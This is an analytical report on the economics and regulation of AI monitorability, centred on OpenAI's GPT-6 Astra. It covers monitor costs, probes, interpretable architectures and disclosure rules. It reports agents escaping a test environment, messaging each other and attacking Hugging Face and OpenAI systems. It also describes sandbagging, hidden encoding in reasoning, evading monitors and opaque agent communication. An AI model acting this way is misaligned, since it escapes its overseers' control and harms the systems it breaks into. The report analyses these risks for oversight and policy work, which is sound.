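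## Why companies might or might not pay for inspectability

OpenAI released Astra knowing that it was harder to monitor than Sol. Other companies will face similar choices, and a common economic argument predicts that they will give up inspectability too easily. It has four premises:

1. Among models of similar quality, cost decides which design companies deploy.
2. A company bears only part of the harm when nobody can inspect its model.
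3. If one company adopts a cheaper, less inspectable design, its rivals have to follow.
4. Companies can't cheaply buy back lost inspectability by other means.

The argument depends on all four. For example, if monitors were cheap and good enough, a company could adopt the cheaper design and spend a little of the savings on monitors without losing anything.

### Cost and capability

In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, compared Astra with its predecessor and its main rival. All three ran at maximum effort, and the figures marked "about" are calculated from the company's percentages.

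| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence Index | 47 | 53 | 53 |
| Cost per task | about $2.04 | $3.26 | $7.63 |
| Output tokens per task | – | 27,000 | 78,000 |
| Coding Agent Index | 55 | 62 | 62 |
| Cost per coding task | about $6.20 | $7.09 | about $11.80 |

Astra matched Fable at less than half the cost per task, and much of the difference comes from its shorter output. At $50 per million output tokens, Astra's 27,000 tokens per task cost $1.35. If it wrote as many tokens as Fable, a task would cost about $5.80. The shorter output also left OpenAI's monitor with less text to check.

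The comparison with Sol suggests the opposite. OpenAI charges 2.5 times as much per token for Astra as for Sol. Astra uses fewer tokens, but a task still costs about 60 percent more. OpenAI evidently expected customers to pay this for a score six points higher. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* puts the median input price at $2 per million tokens, a fifth of Astra's. Without sales figures, these prices and scores don't show how many customers would switch models to save a given amount.

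Customers probably ask first whether a model can do the job, and compare costs only among those that can. Providers still have a reason to choose cheaper designs, because they keep the saving even if no customer switches. If capability matters more than cost, companies also have a reason to adopt any design that raises scores, however hard it is to inspect. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, describes looping as a way to save computing power at a time when many businesses are complaining about the price of the best models. The earlier cost comparison showed that looping mainly saves memory, but a developer can also use it to get a better model for the same money.

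Inspectability could count as part of a model's quality if buyers could compare models on it. Artificial Analysis's comparison covers intelligence, cost, token use and hallucinations, but not monitorability.

### Who bears the harm

Suppose that keeping a model inspectable costs *C* per year and lowers the yearly chance of a serious incident by *d*. An incident does total harm *H*, of which the company bears a share *s*. Inspection is also worth *U* per year to the company for its own work, such as finding bugs. The company gains by paying if

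*s·d·H + U > C*

while society as a whole gains if *d·H + U > C*. With invented figures, let *H* be $20 billion, *d* two percentage points and *C* $300 million. Inspectability then prevents $400 million of expected harm a year, more than it costs. But a company that bears 30 percent of the harm saves only $120 million, so it will pay only if inspection is worth at least another $180 million to its own work.

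The usual reply to the second premise is that *s* and *U* are large. The incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, gives this some support. The incident harmed OpenAI as well as Hugging Face. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, the agents left each other messages in a file store, caused an outage there and later attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could work out what had happened. OpenAI has since said it is investing heavily in monitoring chains of thought in real time.

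The chains of thought helped explain the attack but didn't prevent it. Readable reasoning gives early warning only if someone pays to have it read. One researcher quoted in Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* said agents produce too much activity for people to monitor without more AI.

OpenAI also needs inspection to develop its models. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) calls chain-of-thought monitoring the company's main bet for checking whether a model's training carries over to new situations. Pachocki expects AI progress to "increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". If so, *U* grows as models become more capable, and a company that can't check its models may have to delay the next one.

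This demand doesn't necessarily help outsiders. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the chain of thought from users. Pachocki says the main reason was to protect the reasoning from pressure to look acceptable, and a secondary reason was to keep rivals from training their models on it. A company can therefore value inspection highly and still let outsiders do little of it. It can also find a problem by inspecting a model and release the model anyway.

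Customers want agents they can rely on. Amelia Glaese, a research vice president at OpenAI, told reporters that people have to be able to trust models more as the models act more independently (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). But most customers never see the raw reasoning, so they judge a model by its behavior and reputation. They may reward a company for fewer visible failures but not for inspectability.

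Liability makes a company bear more of the harm its model causes, but its effect on inspectability is less clear. A company that has to compensate victims gains more from catching misconduct early. It may also lose more from keeping a written record, since a chain of thought in which the model discusses breaking a rule could help a victim prove the case. Liability gives companies a clearer reason to make models inspectable if a missing record also counts against them.

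### When rivals have to follow

Several of the experts Kahn quotes mainly feared that OpenAI would make looped layers normal and that other companies would use more of them, until nobody could read the models' reasoning. They were less worried about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki there was reason to worry even if OpenAI went no further.

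Pachocki's warning was also about rivals. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes Pachocki as wanting to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". A company that wrongly believes its competitor gained a large advantage from hidden reasoning may copy a design the competitor never used.

A small example shows when this can happen. Companies A and B each choose between a readable design and a cheap one. If both keep the readable design, each makes a profit of 10 per year. A company that switches alone gains 4 from lower costs and new customers, while the other loses 3. If both switch, competition passes the savings on to customers and neither gains. Each cheap design also costs both companies 1 through expected incidents and lost public trust. The profits, with A's first, are then:

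| | B keeps the readable design | B adopts the cheap design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A keeps the readable design | 10, 10 | 6, 13 |
| A adopts the cheap design | 13, 6 | 8, 8 |

A earns more by switching, whether B stays (13 instead of 10) or switches (8 instead of 6). The same is true for B, so both switch and each earns 8, although both would have preferred the 10 they would have earned if neither had switched.

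A shared limit can hold if the companies meet again and again. Suppose both promise to keep the readable design, and each will switch for good if it discovers that the other has broken the promise. Cheating brings 3 more per year until the other company finds out and 2 less per year from then on. If next year's profit is worth a fraction δ of this year's, and discovery takes *T* years, the promise holds when

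3 · (1 − δ^*T*) ≤ 2 · δ^*T*, that is, when δ^*T* ≥ 0.6

With δ = 0.8, the promise holds as long as each company would discover cheating within about 2.3 years. With δ = 0.5, they would have to discover it within about nine months. Companies might discount the future that steeply if they expect a short lead in AI to become permanent. A fine also helps the promise hold. If an inspector catches cheating with probability *q* in the year it happens and the fine is *F*, a company expects no gain from even one year of cheating once *q·F* reaches 3.

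Precedent matters most in a slightly different game. Suppose the first company to switch to the cheap design pays for failed training runs that the second can avoid, and so earns 9.5 instead of 13. Then neither company wants to switch first, but each still wants to follow. If A thinks the probability that B has switched is *p*, A expects 10 − 4*p* from the readable design and 9.5 − 1.5*p* from the cheap one, so it switches once *p* exceeds 20 percent. A false rumor that B has switched could be enough to start the race, and a credible denial from B could prevent it.

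Abandoning a cheap design is harder for companies than never adopting it. *Racing to Ruin*, a paper by researchers at MIT and Columbia that Clark summarizes, models two companies whose competition risks a disaster that would wipe out both. Each would prefer to stop only after confirming that the other has stopped. When trust is low, the companies always race on until the disaster. When trust is intermediate, both stopping at once and racing to the end are stable outcomes. Faster detection can make things worse at first, because a company loses less by waiting for the other to stop. The model is about halting development, not choosing an architecture, but two companies that already use the cheap design would face a similar problem.

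Companies describe this kind of pressure. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research toward self-improving AI because this is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research", but denies that greatly speeding up the field is the right collective choice. So a company can follow a path it wouldn't choose for the whole industry.

The evidence that rivals must copy a cheaper design is weaker. Fable stayed level with Astra in September at more than twice the cost per task, so a large cost disadvantage doesn't immediately push a company out of the market. On November 20, Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, an open looped model that Artificial Analysis places among the most capable for its number of active parameters. The release shows that looping is spreading, but it may not be a response to Astra, since other companies had published looped models earlier and Inkling 2 Mini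 may have been planned well before September.

Companies that adopt looping also won't necessarily keep adding passes, because each extra pass helps less and training can become unstable. But depth is easier to add to a looped model than to an ordinary one. In an ordinary model, more depth makes all of pretraining slower and more expensive, according to the forum post that quotes Pachocki. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt asks companies to disclose whether they could easily run their current models with more passes, and whether their architecture makes it natural to add far more depth to the next model.

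Such disclosures are directly relevant to *T*, the time it takes to discover cheating. Competitors can't check OpenAI's statements about Astra's depth from outside. Sheffield and colleagues' measure of opaque serial depth gives companies a common quantity to report, but someone still has to verify the reports.

### The price of monitors and probes

Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI could strengthen monitoring by extending chain-of-thought monitoring, adding activation monitoring or getting models to write out more of their reasoning. Writing out more reasoning uses more output tokens. At Astra's price, an extra 10,000 tokens per task would cost a customer $0.50, or 15 percent of the September cost per task. This is a form of the monitorability tax, and it doesn't improve monitoring if the extra text is padding.

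Having a second model read everything can raise costs by as much as 100 percent if it is about as capable as the first, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). A smaller second model costs less. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used fine-tuned models to block help with weapons of mass destruction. These models added 23.7 percent to the cost of inference and raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points.

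*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic then reduced the computing cost in several steps. In the table, the previous generation's cost is 100.

| System | Computing cost | Serious failures found per 1,000 attack attempts | Real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reads prompt and answer together | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
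| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier if needed | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

In the final system, a probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5 percent of the traffic to a larger classifier. If the previous generation cost roughly 23.7 percent of inference, as in the 2025 paper, the final system costs about 0.8 percent.

Probes are so cheap because the served model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a probe that reads all 46 layers of a model with 27 billion weights, with 4,096 activations per layer. It needs

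2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

Cheap probes are useful only if they don't miss too much, so Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the errors that probes and language models made in recognizing requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probe for most purposes scored short windows of text and reported the highest score, so that the rest of a long document couldn't obscure a harmful request.

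| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Selected probe | Simple averaging probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary requests wrongly flagged | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.05% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 11.4% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 16.0% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Attacks in very long texts missed | 6.1% | 13.4% | 3.0% | 99.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 13.5% | 20.9% | 26.3% | 63.3% |

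The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model and was about as accurate overall, but the two made different errors. The probe missed 42 percent of the attacks from an automated red-teaming system, while Flash missed 21 percent. Out of a million ordinary requests, the probe would wrongly flag 7,000 and Flash 3,000. Using the probe for clear cases and sending about 8 percent of requests to Flash gave fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues report that Google has deployed such probes in Gemini, but that these methods do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

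A more recent probe caught more harm in agents' work than a text monitor did. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built the probe for Beam, a Reflection AI model with 501 billion weights. The probe has about 350,000 weights and keeps a running memory, so each score reflects earlier messages as well as the current token. When they set both monitors to flag at most 5 percent of a set of difficult harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1 percent of harmful passages and Kimi K3, reading the text, caught 72.7 percent. The probe was trained on more than a million labelled passages, which probably gave it an advantage over a general-purpose model.

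With 64 users, this probe reduced Beam's output by only 0.6 percent, but that figure excludes the additional GPU on which the probe ran. If the model used eight GPUs, a ninth would add 12.5 percent to the hardware, unless several copies of the model shared it. A probe's arithmetic takes very little compute, but moving the activations and running the service around it may add noticeably to the cost.

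These results are strong evidence against the fourth premise for *known* kinds of misuse, where developers can collect many labelled examples. They are much weaker evidence about models that hide their own misconduct. Nobody has a million verified examples of a frontier model secretly planning sabotage, and there is no particular reason to expect a probe trained on customers' dangerous requests to detect it. A chain of thought can also reveal something that nobody thought to look for, as it did after the Hugging Face incident. A company that pays for a probe therefore regains the ability to detect specific problems, but not the ability to investigate unexpected ones.

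### Models built to be interpretable

A developer could also design a model from the start so that people can follow its mechanism. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most of a model's weights, up to 999 in every 1,000, to zero during training. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so the model is less able to spread one concept over many neurons.

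The researchers trained small models on Python code and searched for the smallest part of each that could still do a simple task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss. One model needed only 12 components and 9 connections to choose the right closing quotation mark. Another counted open brackets by averaging over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that very long lists would dilute this count and make the model fail, and their tests confirmed it. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a 2026 follow-up, reports that people can explain a substantial share of the remaining weights one at a time, far more than in dense models.

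Gao and colleagues estimate that training and serving a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of the same ability. At that rate, a task that costs $3.26 with Astra would cost between $326 and $3,260. The researchers think sparse models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. They propose using them to study dense models, perhaps by training a sparse model to imitate a dense one on a single important subject such as deception.

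In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) made inspectable models cheaper by making the activations sparse instead of the weights. Their ParityTransformer works much like a model with sparse autoencoders built into its layers. A chip would normally have to fetch each feature's direction from memory, which is inefficient for rare features because few tokens use each fetch. The ParityTransformer instead calculates the direction from the feature's number. With 1.3 billion weights, it needed 20 billion training tokens to reach about the same loss as a dense model reached with 3 billion tokens. Mack and colleagues put the full training cost at 8 to 14 times that of a dense model. In tests of steering and other interventions, its features did at least as well as those of a separate sparse autoencoder.

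In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim that interpretability can be cheap. Their company, Guide Labs, trained Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights that must represent its final state mostly through labelled concepts before it selects a word. Each possible word's score is then an exact sum of contributions from those concepts and an unlabelled remainder. For example, if "sol" scores 7.2, the concept of Peru might contribute 4.1, the concept of currency 2.3 and the remainder 0.8.

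The extra part makes up 4 percent of the model's weights. In experiments over a thousandfold range of training compute, it caused a small loss of efficiency that did not grow with size. Steerling-8B came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Guide Labs also had to label more than a trillion tokens of training text with about 33,000 concepts, work that the 4 percent doesn't include.

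Steerling-8B exposes less of its mechanism than a weight-sparse model does, which partly explains why it costs less. A forum post titled *Steerling-8B* argues that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts don't drive its decisions. The exact sum partly answers this objection, because the concepts do contribute to each word's score. But a concept's label may not match what the model uses it for, and the sum covers only the last step. It doesn't show how the earlier layers arrived at the concepts "Peru" and "currency", and any hidden planning would happen in those layers.

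## Commitments and rules that could protect inspectability

Companies can have too little reason to keep their models inspectable, even when society would gain from it. Researchers and governments have proposed commitments by developers, published measurements, legal duties and limits on design. GPT-6 Astra is a good test case for these proposals because OpenAI measured a large fall in monitorability, reported it and released the model anyway.

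### Promises and the supposed red line

In their 2025 position paper, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to agree on standard tests of monitorability, publish the results in each model's system card, and use the scores when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier saved version. They also asked developers to explain in the system card any decision to release a model with a new architecture and no monitorable chain of thought.

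In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, recommended similar norms to the industry. It said that, "all else equal", developers should prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long serial calculations, until interpretability methods offer similar insight. It said they might also reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. It added that other considerations may override these norms.

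When The Information reported that Astra used looped layers, some critics accused OpenAI of breaking a rule. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who runs the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be "violating one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry" (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …*). Marcus (2026) also wrote of a red line in *Red Alert* and pointed to the position paper.

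Neither the position paper nor the Forum's brief contains such a prohibition. In the paper, Korbak and colleagues gave their personal views, not their employers', and expected that a developer might sometimes release a less monitorable model. The Forum stated only a preference. If Astra is looped, OpenAI may have gone against that preference, but it didn't break an agreed rule.

OpenAI did much of what the position paper requested. In April 2026, Guan and colleagues released most of the company's monitorability tests and the code for scoring them, and in September OpenAI published Astra's poor results. But it hasn't explained a decision about architecture, since it hasn't confirmed that Astra is looped.

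In "An Alien Mind", OpenAI's Pachocki writes that the company will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but he doesn't say how low confidence in monitoring would have to fall before it did so. In the Astra system card, which The Stack quotes, OpenAI also promises to "not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that good behavior carries over to new situations. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* points out that OpenAI doesn't define the limit.

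If a company defines such a limit relative to the previous model, the score can still fall a long way over several releases. With a permitted loss of up to 10 percent per release, five releases could reduce the score to 59 percent of its original value (0.9⁵) without breaking the rule. A fixed minimum would prevent this gradual decline. Astra's detection rate in the sandbagging test was below 11 percent, so a minimum of 50 percent, published before training, would have forced OpenAI to hold the model back, improve its monitorability or defend an exception in public.

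According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), new models must already pass alignment tests before staff can use them, and the company could add a monitorability score to those tests. The main drawback would be delay. A fixed minimum score could also keep a better-behaved model off the market. Astra seemed to be such a model, though part of the evidence for its better behavior came from its less revealing chain of thought. Gizmodo reports that Tomek Korbak, lead author of the position paper and by then an OpenAI researcher, wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now".

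Even Pachocki doesn't think company promises are enough. The essay calls for turning them into "widely mandated safety bars", which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

### Five things to disclose

Daniel Kokotajlo, who urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard, said it would take "thoughtful technical specifications" as well as political will. The most detailed attempt at such specifications so far is *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. It describes five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work and proposes a disclosure for each. Davies and Bearman chose the disclosures from 21 candidates, which they scored for how informative, verifiable and practical they were.

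The model would have to write a chain of thought and need it for complex reasoning. Developers would give qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers and government testers, access to the raw text and to relevant details of the architecture. Outsiders couldn't tell from the text alone whether the model needs its chain of thought, because a looped model writes one too.

The text must be *readable*. A language model calibrated against human ratings would score it from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). Poor readability is already a practical problem. When OpenAI reported on a case of misconduct by its agents, it added plain-language interpretations next to the agents' own reasoning.

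The text must be *faithful*, which can fail in three ways that need different tests:

| Failure | Test | Sign of trouble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model settles on an answer and then invents reasons | Add a hint that changes the answer | The reasoning doesn't mention the hint |
| The model needs the extra tokens to compute, but the words don't describe the computation | Alter a step in the reasoning | The answer doesn't change as it should |
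| The model hides information in its choice of words | Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning | The model does worse on the task |

The *monitor must catch harmful behavior*. Developers would publish the share of harmful actions it misses and explain how the tested monitor differs from the one in daily use. Davies and Bearman do not specify whether the monitor covers all of a company's traffic, although incomplete coverage was the gap in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the agents if it had been running.

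Finally, the chain of thought must *add something* to what a monitor can learn from actions. Davies and Bearman call this difference *uplift*. An uplift score can mislead on its own, as these invented detection rates show:

| Monitor sees | Old model | New model A | New model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions only | 50% | 30% | 65% |
| Actions and reasoning | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Uplift | 30 points | 40 points | 15 points |

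Model A has the highest uplift but is the hardest to monitor. Model B's uplift has halved only because its actions reveal more. Davies and Bearman therefore want developers to publish the separate scores too.

Davies and Bearman also checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose today. All three fully report uplift and partly report the other four indicators. Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting all five is feasible because at least one company has reported each. This is convincing for the test scores but less so for outside access and architecture, where every company's disclosure is at most partial and the commercial risk is greatest.

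For Astra, the proposal would mainly have added the missing facts about architecture. OpenAI had already published the bad news, which drew criticism from researchers and questions from US Senator Chris Van Hollen, but the company released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman accept that reputation alone may not preserve monitorability. They expect disclosure to help also by showing each company whether its rivals are keeping to the same norms.

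Publishing the test results should cost companies little, since they already issue system cards. Comparing the results is harder because companies use different methods. Davies and Bearman complain about this, but they don't prescribe particular tests, partly to make the indicators harder to game. One remedy would be for each company to use its best method and also run one small common test.

### Publishing depth and silent reasoning

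A company can reveal how much hidden reasoning its model's design allows without publishing the design. *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, recommends that companies report each model's opaque serial depth. A company could give the figure as a multiple of the depth of an open model that anyone can check. Outside evaluators could verify it by interviewing employees, who would also have a way to report false statements. The evaluators might then never need to see the architecture.

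The reports would cover every general-purpose model inside the company that is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. They would include research prototypes, because abandoning a design costs a company less before it has built a product on it.

Pachocki's statement that Astra is less than twice as deep as GPT-4 resembles such a report, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4's design, and no outsider has verified the comparison. A verified figure would have settled much of the September argument about how extreme Astra's architecture was, though it would not have shown whether the extra depth caused the fall in monitorability.

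Redwood Research therefore suggests also tracking no-CoT capability, meaning what a model can do without written reasoning, and comparing its growth with that of overall capability. Suppose that in past models, each 10-point gain on a general capability index came with a 6-point gain on the same index without written reasoning. If a new design gains 10 points overall and 14 without written reasoning, ordinary progress explains only 6 of the 14. Outsiders would then have reason to look closely at the design, even if they didn't know what had changed. The no-CoT capability and perplexity figures that draganover wants from every leading developer would serve the same purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic have already released perplexity scores.

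Depth is an incomplete measure because agents could communicate by exchanging parts of their KV caches, which people can't read, with only a small increase in depth. Companies would therefore also have to describe how their agents communicate and whether they share memories that aren't text.

The most expensive part of the proposal is stress testing. Testers would give a model a harmful side task and try to get the model to complete it without being caught by a monitor, first with a simple instruction, then with a carefully optimized prompt, and then by training the model to evade detection. Training is needed because a model that is only prompted might deliberately do badly on the test. Outside experts would see the full results, run their own experiments and publish their findings, perhaps every six months.

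Companies would also publish a policy stating which architectures they consider a threat to monitorability, what evidence they would need to approve one, and how they weigh monitorability against performance. Such a policy from OpenAI could have defined the limit that the Astra system card left undefined.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to document the models' architecture, but it doesn't mention the monitorability of written reasoning. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the code's 2025 text, participating developers of the most capable models file a report on each model with the European Commission's AI Office, including a high-level description of its architecture. The code mentions transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning only as an example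 of an emerging safety measure.

Under the code, developers report their evaluations of serious risks to the AI Office, and the evidence can include monitorability. Constantin's claim that the code turns the position paper's request into a filing is therefore broadly true, but the code sets no standard or minimum monitorability score. The public may also learn nothing from the filing, because it goes to the regulator.

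The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026) lists the main powers: demanding documents (Article 91), running its own evaluations (Article 92) and requesting corrective measures (Article 93). For Astra, the AI Office could ask how many passes the model makes, test whether the model can hide its reasoning, and request better monitoring if it finds a serious risk.

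The Act also allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, about four times OpenAI's third-quarter revenue, the maximum is $1.2 billion. If neglecting a duty saved that company $300 million, it would expect to lose money overall if the chance of a full fine were above 25 percent. The threat is credible only if the Office can show that a duty existed, which is difficult without an agreed measure of monitorability.

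In a related objection, Martino Lena argues that developers still largely decide what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing, without having to disclose these as decisions. The article proposes a public list of such choices, which companies would have to disclose but could still make freely. In Astra's case, OpenAI would have had to state how much monitorability it was willing to give up for better behavior. Hungary has suggested going further by placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

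The Stack suggests that the Act's ban on manipulative or deceptive techniques and its logging requirements for high-risk systems could also make European organizations wary of Astra. Neither requires readable reasoning. The ban concerns harm from manipulation, and a log can record everything an agent did without showing why.

### American auditors and bills

American rules are less specific. On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These steps implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. None of these measures is specific to monitorability or architecture.

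The January standards could still cover both. For example, they could require a company to show its auditor that its monitors work on each new model before employees use that model as an agent. OpenAI tightened its own controls on internal use of Astra after the Hugging Face incident, so such a shared standard would not be entirely new to it.

Congress is considering three major AI bills. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would set up evaluations and a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. These general powers would protect monitorability only if the regulator treated a loss of monitorability as a danger. The MONITOR Act would have required OpenAI to get approval before releasing Astra, so officials could have weighed the monitorability results first. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies, where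 they could also see models that are never released. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

### Limits on latent reasoning

Published measurements and general powers do not stop companies from adopting hidden reasoning. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo, 2025), cited by Davies and Bearman, discusses the pressure to adopt designs that reason without text because they could bring large gains in efficiency and capability. A government could limit such designs directly.

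A cap on opaque serial depth would be the simplest limit. The open models that reason in ordinary text stay below 17,000, so a regulator might set the cap there. A model with the layers of Ouro-2.6B would pass with four loops, at about 14,800, and fail with eight. But the cap might not have affected Astra, whose depth is unknown and may be modest. Models could also still do more silently as they got better at predicting text, without any increase in depth.

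Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind propose requiring developers to show that moving away from written reasoning doesn't make models harder to monitor, according to Davies and Bearman. They also suggest protecting transparent architectures through company commitments or possibly regulation.

Such a rule would have to say how large a loss counts. Suppose a monitor catches about 80 percent of misconduct in both an old and a new model. With *n* test runs on each, the 95 percent margin of error for the difference is

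1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / *n*)

This is about 6 percentage points with 300 runs and 2 points with 3,000. No test can therefore prove that nothing was lost, so a regulator would have to set a tolerance, such as 3 points. Astra would have exceeded that tolerance by a wide margin on the sandbagging test, whatever caused the change. The burden would fall mainly on developers of unusual designs, who would have to run large comparisons and might have to wait for permission.

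### More access for auditors

Auditors can check a developer's claims only if they have enough time and access, which Apollo Research and the UK institute lacked with Astra. Davies and Bearman want outside evaluators to work inside the companies or get similarly deep access.

Parts of this have precedents. In a pilot assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, developers shared internal models and their raw chains of thought. Google DeepMind has said it may give auditors raw reasoning when a specific safety question justifies it. Anthropic has said it would "generally seek" to share information about architecture that is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns that such information could easily leak.

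Leaks are a serious concern because rivals could copy an architecture or train models on the raw reasoning. The reasoning can also contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Companies can reduce these risks by having auditors work on company computers and by relying on interviews to verify simple facts such as depth. Full access would have let auditors run the most informative experiments on Astra, such as running the same weights with fewer passes. They would still have needed the power to delay the release, or at least to publish their objections before it.

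Britain's main contribution is research and testing. AISI has made monitorability a research priority and tests models from several companies before release, so it can show trends across companies that an individual system card can't. Over time, its methods could become the common tests that Davies and Bearman say are missing.

Governments could also pay for tools to inspect new architectures. Many of the tools in the transfer studies still need testing on large hybrid and looped models, and a company that paid for this work would share the benefit with its rivals and outside auditors. A useful first project would be to train the matched pair of ordinary and looped models described earlier and release both publicly, with their saved versions. This project wouldn't have been ready in time to change Astra, and small public models may not behave like the largest private ones. But if the tools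 worked, they would reduce the need to restrict new designs.

### Three tests for any rule

A rule can fail because it doesn't reach the developer, because the developer can pass its tests without being monitorable, or because it locks in today's architecture. The proposals differ in where they are weakest:

| Proposal | Open-weight and foreign developers | Passing tests without real monitorability | Locking in one architecture |
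| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company promises | Bind only those who make them | Easy if a company chooses its own test | Low risk, since companies can revise them |
| Published indicators | Outsiders can measure open models, but closed foreign ones can stay private | Harder with several indicators and outside access | Low risk |
| EU powers | Reach foreign companies that sell in Europe | The Commission can run its own tests | Low risk, since the duties are general |
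| Cap on depth | Users can add passes to some open models | A model under the cap can still hide its reasoning | High risk |
| Proof before adoption | Needs a law that reaches the developer | A serious risk if the tests are weak | Moderate risk, since good evidence allows a new design |
| Auditor access | Closed foreign developers can refuse | Low risk if auditors can train the model to evade monitors | Low risk |
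| Public tools | Available to everyone | A tool can give false confidence | Low risk |

Open models are easier to inspect but harder to control. Anyone can read their raw reasoning and count their layers, so researchers don't have to trust the developer of Kimi K3 about its design. But nobody can make every user run a monitor, and someone who downloads Huginn can choose how many passes it makes. Rules on monitoring would have to cover the companies that serve such models as well as those that train them. A purely American agreement would leave out the Chinese developers of many leading open models, which could make American companies less willing to keep it.

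Gaming a test doesn't require intent to deceive. OpenAI released most of its monitorability tests, which let other developers measure their own models but also meant the tests could end up in training data. A model might then learn to disclose its use of a hint in familiar questions without becoming more open elsewhere. Auditors can reduce this risk by keeping some tests private, replacing them regularly and studying real cases of misconduct, which developers can't prepare for in the same way.

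Rules about training can also block useful inventions. A law that strictly applied OpenAI's policy of not supervising its models' reasoning would forbid the method of Anwar and colleagues, who made reasoning easier to monitor by training it directly. Korbak and colleagues warned that firm commitments to preserve the chain of thought in its current form could hinder better safety methods. A rule that set a minimum for what monitors must be able to detect would allow direct training of reasoning as long as monitors still met that minimum.
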